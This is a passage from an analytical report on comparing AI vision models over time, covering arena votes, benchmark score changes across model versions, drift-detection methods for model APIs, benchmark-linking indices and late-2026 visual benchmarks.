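| 3 | GPT-5.2 (chat version) | 1,278 ± 13 | 1–6 | 2,922 | 51% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1,274 ± 8 | 1–6 | 12,634 | 52% |
| 10 | Moonshot's top model, the highest-rated open model | 1,245 ± 10 | 5–18 | 6,469 | 56% |
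| 26 | Anthropic's top model | 1,208 ± 16 | 16–37 | 1,333 | 61% |

The top four models were too close to rank from the votes. Gemini 3 Flash cost a quarter as much per token as Gemini 3 Pro, yet voters would have preferred its answers to Gemini 3 Pro's almost half the time.

Anthropic's low position is weak evidence of how good its best models were at the time. Arena's changelog, which goes back to July 2025, lists no Claude model added to the vision ranking until Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 31 March 2026. The March table therefore compares older Claude models with much newer rivals. Opus 4.6 soon took first place, 11 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although its interval of ±15 was too wide to establish a lead.

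The order has changed further since then. Arena added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to the vision ranking in September and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. According to the changelog, it had not added any Gemini 4 model by 26 October, although it had added Gemini 4 Argon to three other rankings. A model can therefore be missing from the top of the vision ranking only because Arena has not added it.

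### Where votes and benchmarks disagree

Rankings by votes sometimes agree with benchmark rankings. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, led the March standings and also beat GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. But the two rankings can also differ sharply. In the VisionArena data, GPT-4o ranked first, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then Gemini 1.5 Pro. On BlindTest, which uses simple shapes and crossing lines, Claude came first of the three and GPT-4o last. Few people ask chatbots to count line crossings, so a model that does it badly loses few votes.

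Claude 3 Opus also did worse with voters than its benchmark scores might suggest. It beat GPT-4V on all five image benchmarks in Anthropic's table, but voters ranked it eighth, three places below GPT-4 Turbo. This may be partly because the GPT-4 Turbo that voters saw was newer than the GPT-4V in the table.

Votes can also favor a good conversational model over one that reasons more. In LMArena's *Vision Arena* ranking of 6 October 2025, a March version of ChatGPT-4o shared first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 had been in the ranking since August but was rated no higher than either. Extra reasoning helps with difficult exam questions but may add little to a caption or a joke.

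Votes and test results differed again in November 2026, though the votes were on text rather than images. No OpenAI model was among the top 15 in Arena's text ranking, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only two tasks behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' test of scientific images. The top 15 models in Arena's ranking were within 34 points of one another, so voters would be expected to choose the first over the fifteenth only 55% of the time.

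## Comparing models over time when they change and are withdrawn

In March 2024, Anthropic listed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.5% on MMMU and 80.3% on AI2D. Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* listed a model of the same name at 62.2% and 94.4%. Claude 3 Opus, whose scores were the same in both tables, went from leading Gemini 1.5 Pro on three of the five image benchmarks to trailing it on all five.

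### Two models called Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, announced an update on 14 May. Anthropic's tables don't distinguish the two versions, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models* gives them separate columns:

| Benchmark | Anthropic, March | Google, February version | Google, May version | Anthropic, June |
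|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 58.5 | 58.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| MathVista | 52.1 | 54.7 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| AI2D | 80.3 | – | – | 94.4 |
| ChartQA | 81.3 | – | – | 87.2 |
| DocVQA | 86.5 | – | – | 93.1 |

The whole 3.7-point gain on MMMU is the difference between Google's scores for the two versions. The simplest explanation is the change of version, but Google's page doesn't list the test conditions, so a change of prompt could also have contributed.

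The MathVista score rose by 11.8 points, but not all of that can come from the update. Google later gave the February version a score 2.6 points higher than the one Anthropic had copied from Google in March, which leaves 9.2 points between the February and May versions. The score of the older Gemini 1.0 Pro also rose, from 45.2% to 46.6%, so Google probably ran the test again under different conditions.

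The AI2D gain is the largest and the hardest to explain. Gemini's error rate fell by more than two thirds on AI2D but by less than a tenth on MMMU. Anthropic had gained three to four points on AI2D just by enlarging images, so some of Gemini's 14.1 points may well have come from the testing procedure. Google's table can't show whether they did because it leaves out AI2D.

The OpenAI scores are even less comparable, because both the model and the tester changed between the two tables. The March table lists GPT-4V at 56.8% on MMMU, measured by the benchmark's creators in 2023. The June table lists GPT-4 Turbo at 63.1%, taken from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 11.2 points higher than GPT-4V on AI2D and 8.2 higher on MathVista, but 0.4 lower on ChartQA and 1.2 lower on DocVQA. On ChartQA, GPT-4V had received four worked examples and GPT-4 Turbo none.

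According to Anthropic's caption, all models in the June table used chain-of-thought on MMMU. But Claude 3 Opus has the same MMMU score, 59.4%, as in March, when Anthropic marked the model's MathVista and ChartQA scores as using chain-of-thought but not its MMMU score. Either the March table lacked a mark or the June caption is wrong.

A tester would need at least one more score, such as GPT-4V's under OpenAI's procedure, to tell how much of the 6.3-point gain on MMMU came from the model and how much from the testing procedure.

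### Four causes of a changed score

The score attached to a model's name can change for four main reasons, which call for different checks:

| Cause | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model under an old name | Many answers change from one date on, often in style and length too | Run the same questions on snapshots from before and after that date |
| An unannounced change in serving | Answers shift, sometimes only slightly or only for some requests, while the version name stays the same | Repeat fixed control questions and compare the shift with normal variation between runs |
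| A changed test procedure | The score of an unchanged snapshot moves | Run one snapshot under both procedures |
| A corrected benchmark | Scores move only on the questions that someone edited | Mark stored replies with the old and new answer keys |

A company that serves a model can, for example, store its weights at lower precision to save money, edit the system prompt or move the model to different hardware. It can also introduce bugs by mistake. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If accuracy on those requests had fallen by 20 points, a benchmark score would have dropped by 3.2 points, about the margin of error on MMMU's 900 validation questions.

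A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

### What the 2023 drift study measured

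The best-known evidence that models change over time comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study shows how much two versions can differ, but not that OpenAI changed a model secretly.

The most famous result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the study's first version, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The article also reported a test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June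 version called almost every number composite.

The current version of the study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. This better set of questions cut the apparent decline between the same two snapshots from 95.2 percentage points to 32.9.

Even the 84.0% is weak evidence of mathematical skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only for these factors and called every other number prime would score about 91%. AI as Normal Technology used composites with no factor below 30 and found that all four versions were equally bad.

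The result also depended on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| GPT-4 version | Without chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The June version was 8.6 points worse with one prompt and 32.9 points worse with the other. It mostly did not follow the instruction to reason, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Because the drop depended on the prompt, a single figure for the effect of the new version would be misleading. The same could be true of GPT-4V and GPT-4 Turbo on MMMU.

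The coding test partly measured formatting. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the text that wasn't code, the share that passed rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. The test had only 50 problems, so this gain of nine could be luck, but there is no sign of a decline.

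AI as Normal Technology argues that the study shows a change in behaviour, not in capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt). This is a fair objection to the headlines, but a company that fed GPT-4's replies straight into other software would still have had a broken product. Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity, since each measures behaviour under a particular prompt.

Overall scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Rerunning the survey without changing versions altered only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's, so random variation explains little of the 27%.

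The study provides almost no evidence about image input, because the models received the coloured grids in its 467 "visual reasoning" puzzles as arrays of numbers. GPT-4's score on these puzzles rose by about two points, to 27.4%.

### Detecting changes from outside

Running a full benchmark every day is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper signs of change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. These numbers vary a little from run to run, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare two periods:

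S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate it.

In tests on open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a test of 100 algebra questions.

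For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models served by outside companies, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the average rate, the chance of finding none would have been below 1%, assuming independent changes. This is fairly good evidence that those OpenAI models were more stable than most. But the researchers set a high threshold for flagging changes in real services, so they could have missed small ones. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes.

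Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log probabilities, but the method in the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's reply. The researchers find prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, tiny numerical differences between runs determine the choice between them, so an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

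The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them appears in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that serves open models. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with about twice as many parameters.

A provider might also dishonestly charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) describes an audit that can detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, and reports that the audit passed all 26 endpoints that were serving the correct model in the ordinary way. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's replies with those of an authentic copy on the tester's own computer. Testers can't do this for closed models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude.

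A tester can check whether a closed model has changed by comparing samples of its text from different dates, as *You've Changed* (2025) does. This can reveal a change after the first sample, but not whether the provider was serving the right model to begin with. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the correct model, which is one of the evasions that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines.

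None of these text prompts would reveal a change in how a company shrinks images, so tests of visual understanding also need control questions with pictures, including some with small print.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Companies eventually withdraw their old models. OpenAI shut down the preview version of GPT-4V in December 2024, and Google withdrew Gemini 1.0 Pro in 2025. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025 and Claude 3 Opus from general use in January 2026.

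Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests of GPT-4V and Gemini from the December 2023 comparisons. Of the three models that Fu and colleagues ran on MME, only Sphinx had public weights. Some gaps in the early comparisons are also permanent now. For example, no one outside OpenAI can now measure GPT-4V's missing Maj@32 score on MMMU.

Testing a model's successor can't replace testing the model itself, because a newer model can be better at one visual task and worse at another. GPT-5.6, for example, was better than GPT-5.5 at detecting objects but worse at extracting text.

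### Snapshots, stored replies and control questions

Using a snapshot instead of a general model name prevents the confusion over Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only while the company keeps the snapshot available. In 2023, OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months, according to AI as Normal Technology.

If a tester keeps every image, prompt and raw reply, others can mark the replies again even after the model is withdrawn, for example when someone corrects the answer key or finds a fault in the marking program. Chen and colleagues published theirs, so the critics could check what the models had written. If a judge model is withdrawn, a new judge can mark the old and new replies together. This avoids comparing scores from two different judges, which would mix a change in the model with a change in the marking.

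Control questions show whether a model has changed between two dates. Kaplan recommends starting with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. Suppose a tester asks a model 400 image questions twice on the same day, and 20 of the answers switch between right and wrong. By the paired formula given earlier, the standard error of the difference is √20 / 400, or 1.1 points, so two runs of an unchanged model should usually score within about 2.2 points of each other.

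The number of switched answers is also informative. If 48 answers switch a month later, something has probably changed, even if the gains and losses cancel out in the score.

The controls should cover more than one reasoning setting. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on data containing increasing shares of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about safety hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose. Answers to visual questions may not follow this pattern, but testing at only one setting could miss a change at the other.

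### Linking an old test to a new one

Researchers can't run a withdrawn model on a new test, but if they have run other models on both the old and the new test, those results can link the two.

MMMU and MMMU-Pro make a convenient example. A score p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a score of 80% means odds of 4, or four correct answers for every wrong one. Three models from 2024 have scores on both tests:

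| Model | MMMU | Odds | MMMU-Pro | Odds | First odds ÷ second odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 2.24 | 51.9% | 1.08 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 2.15 | 51.5% | 1.06 | 2.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2% | 1.65 | 46.9% | 0.88 | 1.86 |

A model's odds of answering correctly are roughly half as high on MMMU-Pro as on MMMU. GPT-4V scored 56.8% on MMMU, or odds of 1.31. Halving those odds to 0.66 gives an estimated score of 40% on MMMU-Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.8% on MMMU-Pro, or odds of 6.58. Doubling those odds to 13.2 gives an estimated score of 93% on MMMU.

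Astra's published score is 30 points higher than GPT-4V's, but the two scores come from different tests. Astra's estimated lead when both models are compared on the same test is 36 points on MMMU and 47 on MMMU-Pro, so comparing the published scores directly understates progress.

The estimates assume that the odds halve for every model, weak or strong. In the table, the ratio is smaller for Gemini, the weakest of the three. If that trend were linear in the log odds, GPT-4V would score 43% on MMMU-Pro and Astra 97% on MMMU. The two estimates for Astra imply error rates of 7% and 3%, and we can't tell which is closer from three models with similar scores.

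Using a current model as the link would not help much, because small differences in accuracy near the top of a saturated test change the odds of a correct answer a lot, from 32 to 1 at 97% to 99 to 1 at 99%. Linking also fails if the linking model changed between the two tests. This may have happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro, since the MMMU column uses the May version and the MMMU-Pro column may use a later one.

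### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links dozens of tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those in the data, paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

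where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The halving rule is the special case in which α is 1 for both tests and MMMU-Pro's difficulty is 0.69 higher than MMMU's.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the links make up for the missing scores. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3 Opus at 1.67, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

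Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no natural unit, because stretching or shifting the whole scale fits the data equally well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point lead is half the distance between those two models, not a 10% advantage. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the current index covers 41 benchmarks, and its *Methodology* says the index now uses Bayesian statistics, which build uncertainty into the results.

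Epoch AI's index includes a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, according to Epoch's *FAQ*. Some results come from developers, who may publish only their best ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. These steps reduce the bias, but a company can still train its models to do well on the index's benchmarks.

The formula uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence. It also probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

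The most important assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that a single number predicted most scores well, but not those on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Gemini models scored higher on GeoBench than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis in which a second number was needed to explain much of the remaining variation. This second number was high for models that were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models.

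The index is a poor guide to visual understanding because its five groups of benchmarks, as listed in *Frontier Lag* (2026), are coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A model could rise in the index without getting better at reading a chart.

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular domains, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't be used to assess long-term trends because they take each benchmark's difficulty from the general index. To measure progress in vision, someone would have to fit the formula to image benchmarks alone, using model versions identified by date and enough models tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

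## How the leading models of late 2026 rank on different visual tasks

In the broadest visual study of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat five other models on nearly every task. It also led a test of everyday inference from pictures. But Gemini 4 models came first at drawing precise maps of an image and reading scientific figures, and Claude Fable 5.2 came first at producing documents from technical files. The rankings differ partly because the tests rarely included the same models.

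### Six models on 34 capabilities

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, published by Rasheed and colleagues on 28 September 2026, tested six models on 55 benchmarks and grouped the results into 34 capabilities. Astra had the best score on 32 of them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat it by 1.3 points on video understanding, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it by 3.7 points on reasoning about satellite and aerial images.

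These are nine of the rows. The table omits Kimi K3, the sixth model, which never came first.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.8-Max | Muse Spark 1.3 | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | 98.1 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 96.3 | – | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 89.5 | – | 89.3 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 76.1 | – | 94.0 |
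| Logic puzzles | 81.1 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 67.5 | 57.6 | – | 87.0 |
| Spatial reasoning, flat | 96.0 | 79.3 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 82.6 | – | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning, 3D and several views | 89.6 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 77.0 | 77.2 | – | 94.1 |
| Object detection | 89.1 | 31.1 | 69.7 | 87.0 | 46.5 | 78.4 | – |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.44 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

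The depth error is the average, over the points in the image, of

|estimated distance − true distance| / true distance.

An error of 0.63 means that the estimates were off by 63% of the true distance on average.

The order behind Astra depends heavily on the task. Without Astra, Qwen would have led on 15 of the 34 capabilities, Fable 5 on seven, Muse Spark on six, Gemini on three and Kimi on two, with Qwen and Muse Spark tied on the remaining one. Fable 5 was second at reading text and documents but last at object detection, 58 points behind Astra. It can give coordinates, since it scored 87.0 on the related task of finding the one object that a phrase describes, less than a point behind Qwen. It evidently struggled to find every object in a picture.

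Three of the 34 rows cover generating, editing and restoring images rather than understanding them. Astra's scores for generating and editing also depended on a separate OpenAI image model.

### Interpreting and measuring

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that these models are now good at interpreting images but still weaker at measuring them. For example, Astra answered questions about videos better than the reference model (74.3 against 71.5), but was 6.5 points behind a specialist model at outlining objects consistently from frame to frame. It scored 86.0 on medical questions with images, but only 23.8 on microscopy and pathology. In the pathology images, models could often find and outline a cell nucleus but not identify its type. Astra's error in reconstructing a 3D scene from several views was 2.3 times that of the specialist model.

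The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Astra beat the specialist on detection and segmentation, which both require precise locations. The best model was still 21.9 points behind people on visual recognition, even though that task seems to require little measurement.

The choice of reference models also makes the pattern look neater than it is. For depth, reconstruction, body pose and pathology, the researchers used real specialists. For several tasks that depend more on interpretation, the "specialist" was wholly or partly an earlier general model:

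- GPT-5.6 Sol for medical questions
- GPT-5.4 for reasoning about satellite and aerial images
- Gemini 2.5 Pro for finding a described object in three dimensions
- OpenAI's o1, together with a second model, for video understanding.

All six models beat the reference score of 46.5 on finding objects in three dimensions. That score came from an older Gemini, although the text presents beating it as outperforming the specialist. Astra scored 73.8 on the same task, and people scored 95.0. The caption of the main table explains that some references are earlier general models, but someone who read only the text could easily think that general models had overtaken purpose-built ones on these tasks. The results for detection and segmentation are much better evidence for that claim.

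All six models beat the human score of 89.3 on documents and charts, by 0.2 to 3.5 points. But that score probably includes CharXiv's human score, which may be too low.

### Old rivals for a new model

The study can't show how Astra compares with Google's or Anthropic's best models of late 2026. Astra came out in September 2026, the month of the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much older, and Arena's voters had already ranked a preview of it in March. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model two days after the study appeared, too late to be included. Newer Anthropic models had replaced Fable 5 by the time most people read the results.

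Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from October, tested both old and new Claude models, so it gives an idea of how much a lead depends on the rival's age. Astra led the older Fable 5 by 19.1 points but led the newer Claude Opus 5.5 by only 9.0.

Rasheed and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, which may also have penalised models that expect coordinates in another format. They published no confidence intervals, so small leads, such as Astra's 0.6 points on text recognition, are hard to interpret. Leads of ten points or more, as on logic puzzles and 3D reasoning, are much less likely to be due to chance. Models can answer many questions in MedXpertQA-MM, one of the benchmarks used, without the images, so the medical score is weaker evidence of visual understanding than the spatial scores.

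### Humanity's Sixth Sense

One question in this benchmark shows a long shelf of bound law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. The correct answer is yes, because the shelf has gaps. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts.

Elorian, an AI company, built the benchmark with Scale AI, which sells training data. Both gain from showing that current models lack a skill. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes their methods in detail, and its checks are better than those in most such papers.

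The benchmark has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about silent video clips. They concern what a scene implies but doesn't show, such as what happened just before, what will fit where, or why someone stopped running. People wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers rejected 85% of them over three rounds. The reviewers threw out any question that someone could answer from a sharp close-up, any that needed expert knowledge, and any they disagreed on.

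Models answer in their own words. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against a short list of required points, and the answer counts only if it includes them all. Here are the results for selected models:

| Model | All questions, % | Images, % | Video, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 ± 4.1 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 ± 3.8 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
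| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 ± 3.8 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 ± 3.7 | 47.2 | 34.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 ± 3.6 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37.4 ± 3.5 | 44.8 | 28.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.5 ± 3.7 | 37.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0 ± 3.6 | 38.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with nothing to look at | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 2.4 | 11.7 |

Astra leads Sol by about 2.5 standard errors, even without pairing their results by question, and leads Opus 5.5 by more than three. The test can't reliably rank Sol against Opus 5.5, or Opus 5.5 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last row shows that the questions are very hard to answer from the text alone, unlike those in many older benchmarks.

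On still images, Astra leads Opus 5.5 by only 4.3 points, which could be luck with 288 questions. Most of its overall lead comes from video, where the models may not have received the same material. Guo and colleagues gave the whole file to models that accept video and up to 500 still frames to the others, or fewer if their limit was lower. The number of frames can affect scores a lot. Astra's video score rose by 17.9 points when the number went from 10 to 500.

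Astra also did very badly on questions about whether someone or something can reach a place. At the highest settings tested, it got 22% of these right, compared with 59% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The percentages suggest a set of 27 questions, with 6 correct answers for Astra and 16 for Opus. The sample is small and this is the most extreme of 11 categories, but the gap between Astra and Opus is about three standard errors. The result is surprising given Astra's 96.0 for flat spatial reasoning in the September study.

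Letting the models inspect images with tools changed the comparison more than any other adjustment. On a subset of 388 questions, Fable 5.1 scored 41.2% in a single call and 57.7% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Astra scored 59.3% inside Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, so its lead over Fable 5.1 shrank from more than ten points to 1.6. Fable 5.1 used about 42,000 reasoning tokens per question in Claude Code, far more than the OpenAI models used in Codex. Closer inspection helped models find details they had missed, but it hardly reduced their mistakes about depth.

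The choice of judge probably didn't affect the ranking. Guo and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade five models' answers. The judges agreed on more than 95% of the answers, and Claude Opus 5 graded its own slightly lower than the other judges did.

The 40-point gap between Astra and people is less certain. The reviewers kept only questions on which they all agreed, which raises the human score. Some of the listed answers are also stricter than necessary. One question asks from which side of the frame a traveller entered a painted landscape. The listed answer is the bottom edge, so Astra, Gemini and Claude got no credit for choosing the lower left. Questions about people's intentions measure agreement with the annotators, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and a different group might read some scenes differently. These problems are unlikely to account for all 40 points,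 since people were still right 85.7% of the time on questions they felt unsure about.

### Plans, schematics and scans

In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a test of office work that depends on images. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 private tasks from ten industries. A model receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and must produce a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or marked-up image. The model has up to 250 turns, during which it can run code, search the web and view images.

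Experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria for each task and divided them into basic checks and harder ones. The main score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that a model meets. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 third with 53%.

An Anthropic model came first on the test, which Google DeepMind built and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged. No OpenAI model made the top three, so crude favoritism toward either company's models is unlikely. But Google DeepMind also chose what counts as good visual work, and outsiders can't check the tasks because they are private.

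The lead is also small. Artificial Analysis' announcement gives no confidence intervals, so this is a rough estimate. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 200 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two models' scores also have a correlation of 0.5, a three-point lead would be about 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Fable 5.2 also cost $31.97 per task, five times as much as Carbon.

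The leading model varied by industry and file type. Fable 5.2 led or shared the lead in five of the ten industries, including engineering and finance. Opus 5.5 led in construction and education, Gemini 4 Argon in science, and Carbon in healthcare. Fable 5.2 was first or joint first at producing PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the two Gemini models were best at marking up images. Fable 5.2's overall lead may therefore come as much from writing and formatting as from vision. A company that wants faults marked on a drawing has some reason to prefer Gemini, even though Fable 5.2 led overall.

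### Easy questions that chatbots got wrong

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written by students on a graduate AI course in Switzerland. In October 2025, each student proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed. After cleaning, 235 questions remained. Most involved only text or asked for a generated image, and about 43 required a written answer about a picture.

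On those 43, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.9% over four attempts, Gemini 3 Flash 64.5% and GPT-5.5 58.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 8.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about nine points without pairing, so the test can't rank them. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Gemini on text questions (84.0% against 83.3%), so its weakness may have been in vision. Every model had trouble counting objects, with the best getting 57% on 21 counting questions.

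Gemini 3 Flash solved 83.7% of the picture questions at least once in four attempts, compared with 76.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash, the cheaper model, may therefore suit a user who can check answers easily.

The study, from July 2026, included no Claude model and predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4. It also had no human score to show how easy the questions are for people. Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers, but a check against human markers found 96.6% agreement on written answers and no sign that it favored Google's models. More seriously, the students wrote most of their questions to defeat two particular chatbots, which puts those models and perhaps their successors at a disadvantage.

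### What the companies emphasise

In 2023 and 2024, Google and Anthropic gave image benchmarks their own tables in their model releases. The announcements of autumn 2026 put other abilities first. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's new model for coding, office work and cyber defence. A month later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) emphasised cybersecurity and long tasks.

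OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things in screenshots, among its computer-use results. It also reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, so a failure can come from poor planning as well as from misreading the screen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which covers the next version, has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) highlights one result that may involve vision, from a science test in which models interpret biological data.

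This emphasis makes sense for companies that now sell agents, but it doesn't much help a buyer who wants to know whether a model can read an X-ray or a floor plan. Outside testers provide more of that information, but later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, too late for most of the autumn's visual tests. It leads the MMMU-Pro ranking and scored 79 on a trial robotics test, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 ranks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same site's general index.

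### Who leads which test

The table adds two tests from earlier sections, MarrBench (precise maps of an image) and VIALS-AA (scientific figures). "Runner-up" means the best model from another company.

| Test | Date | Leader | Runner-up | Lead, points | Is the lead clear? | Notable models absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-Spots-Bench, picture questions | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.9 | GPT-5.5, 58.7 | 8.2 | No | All Claude models, GPT-6, Gemini 4 |
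| Hard Vision, Easy Vision | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, on 32 of 34 capabilities | Varies | Varies | On many capabilities, probably | Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 |
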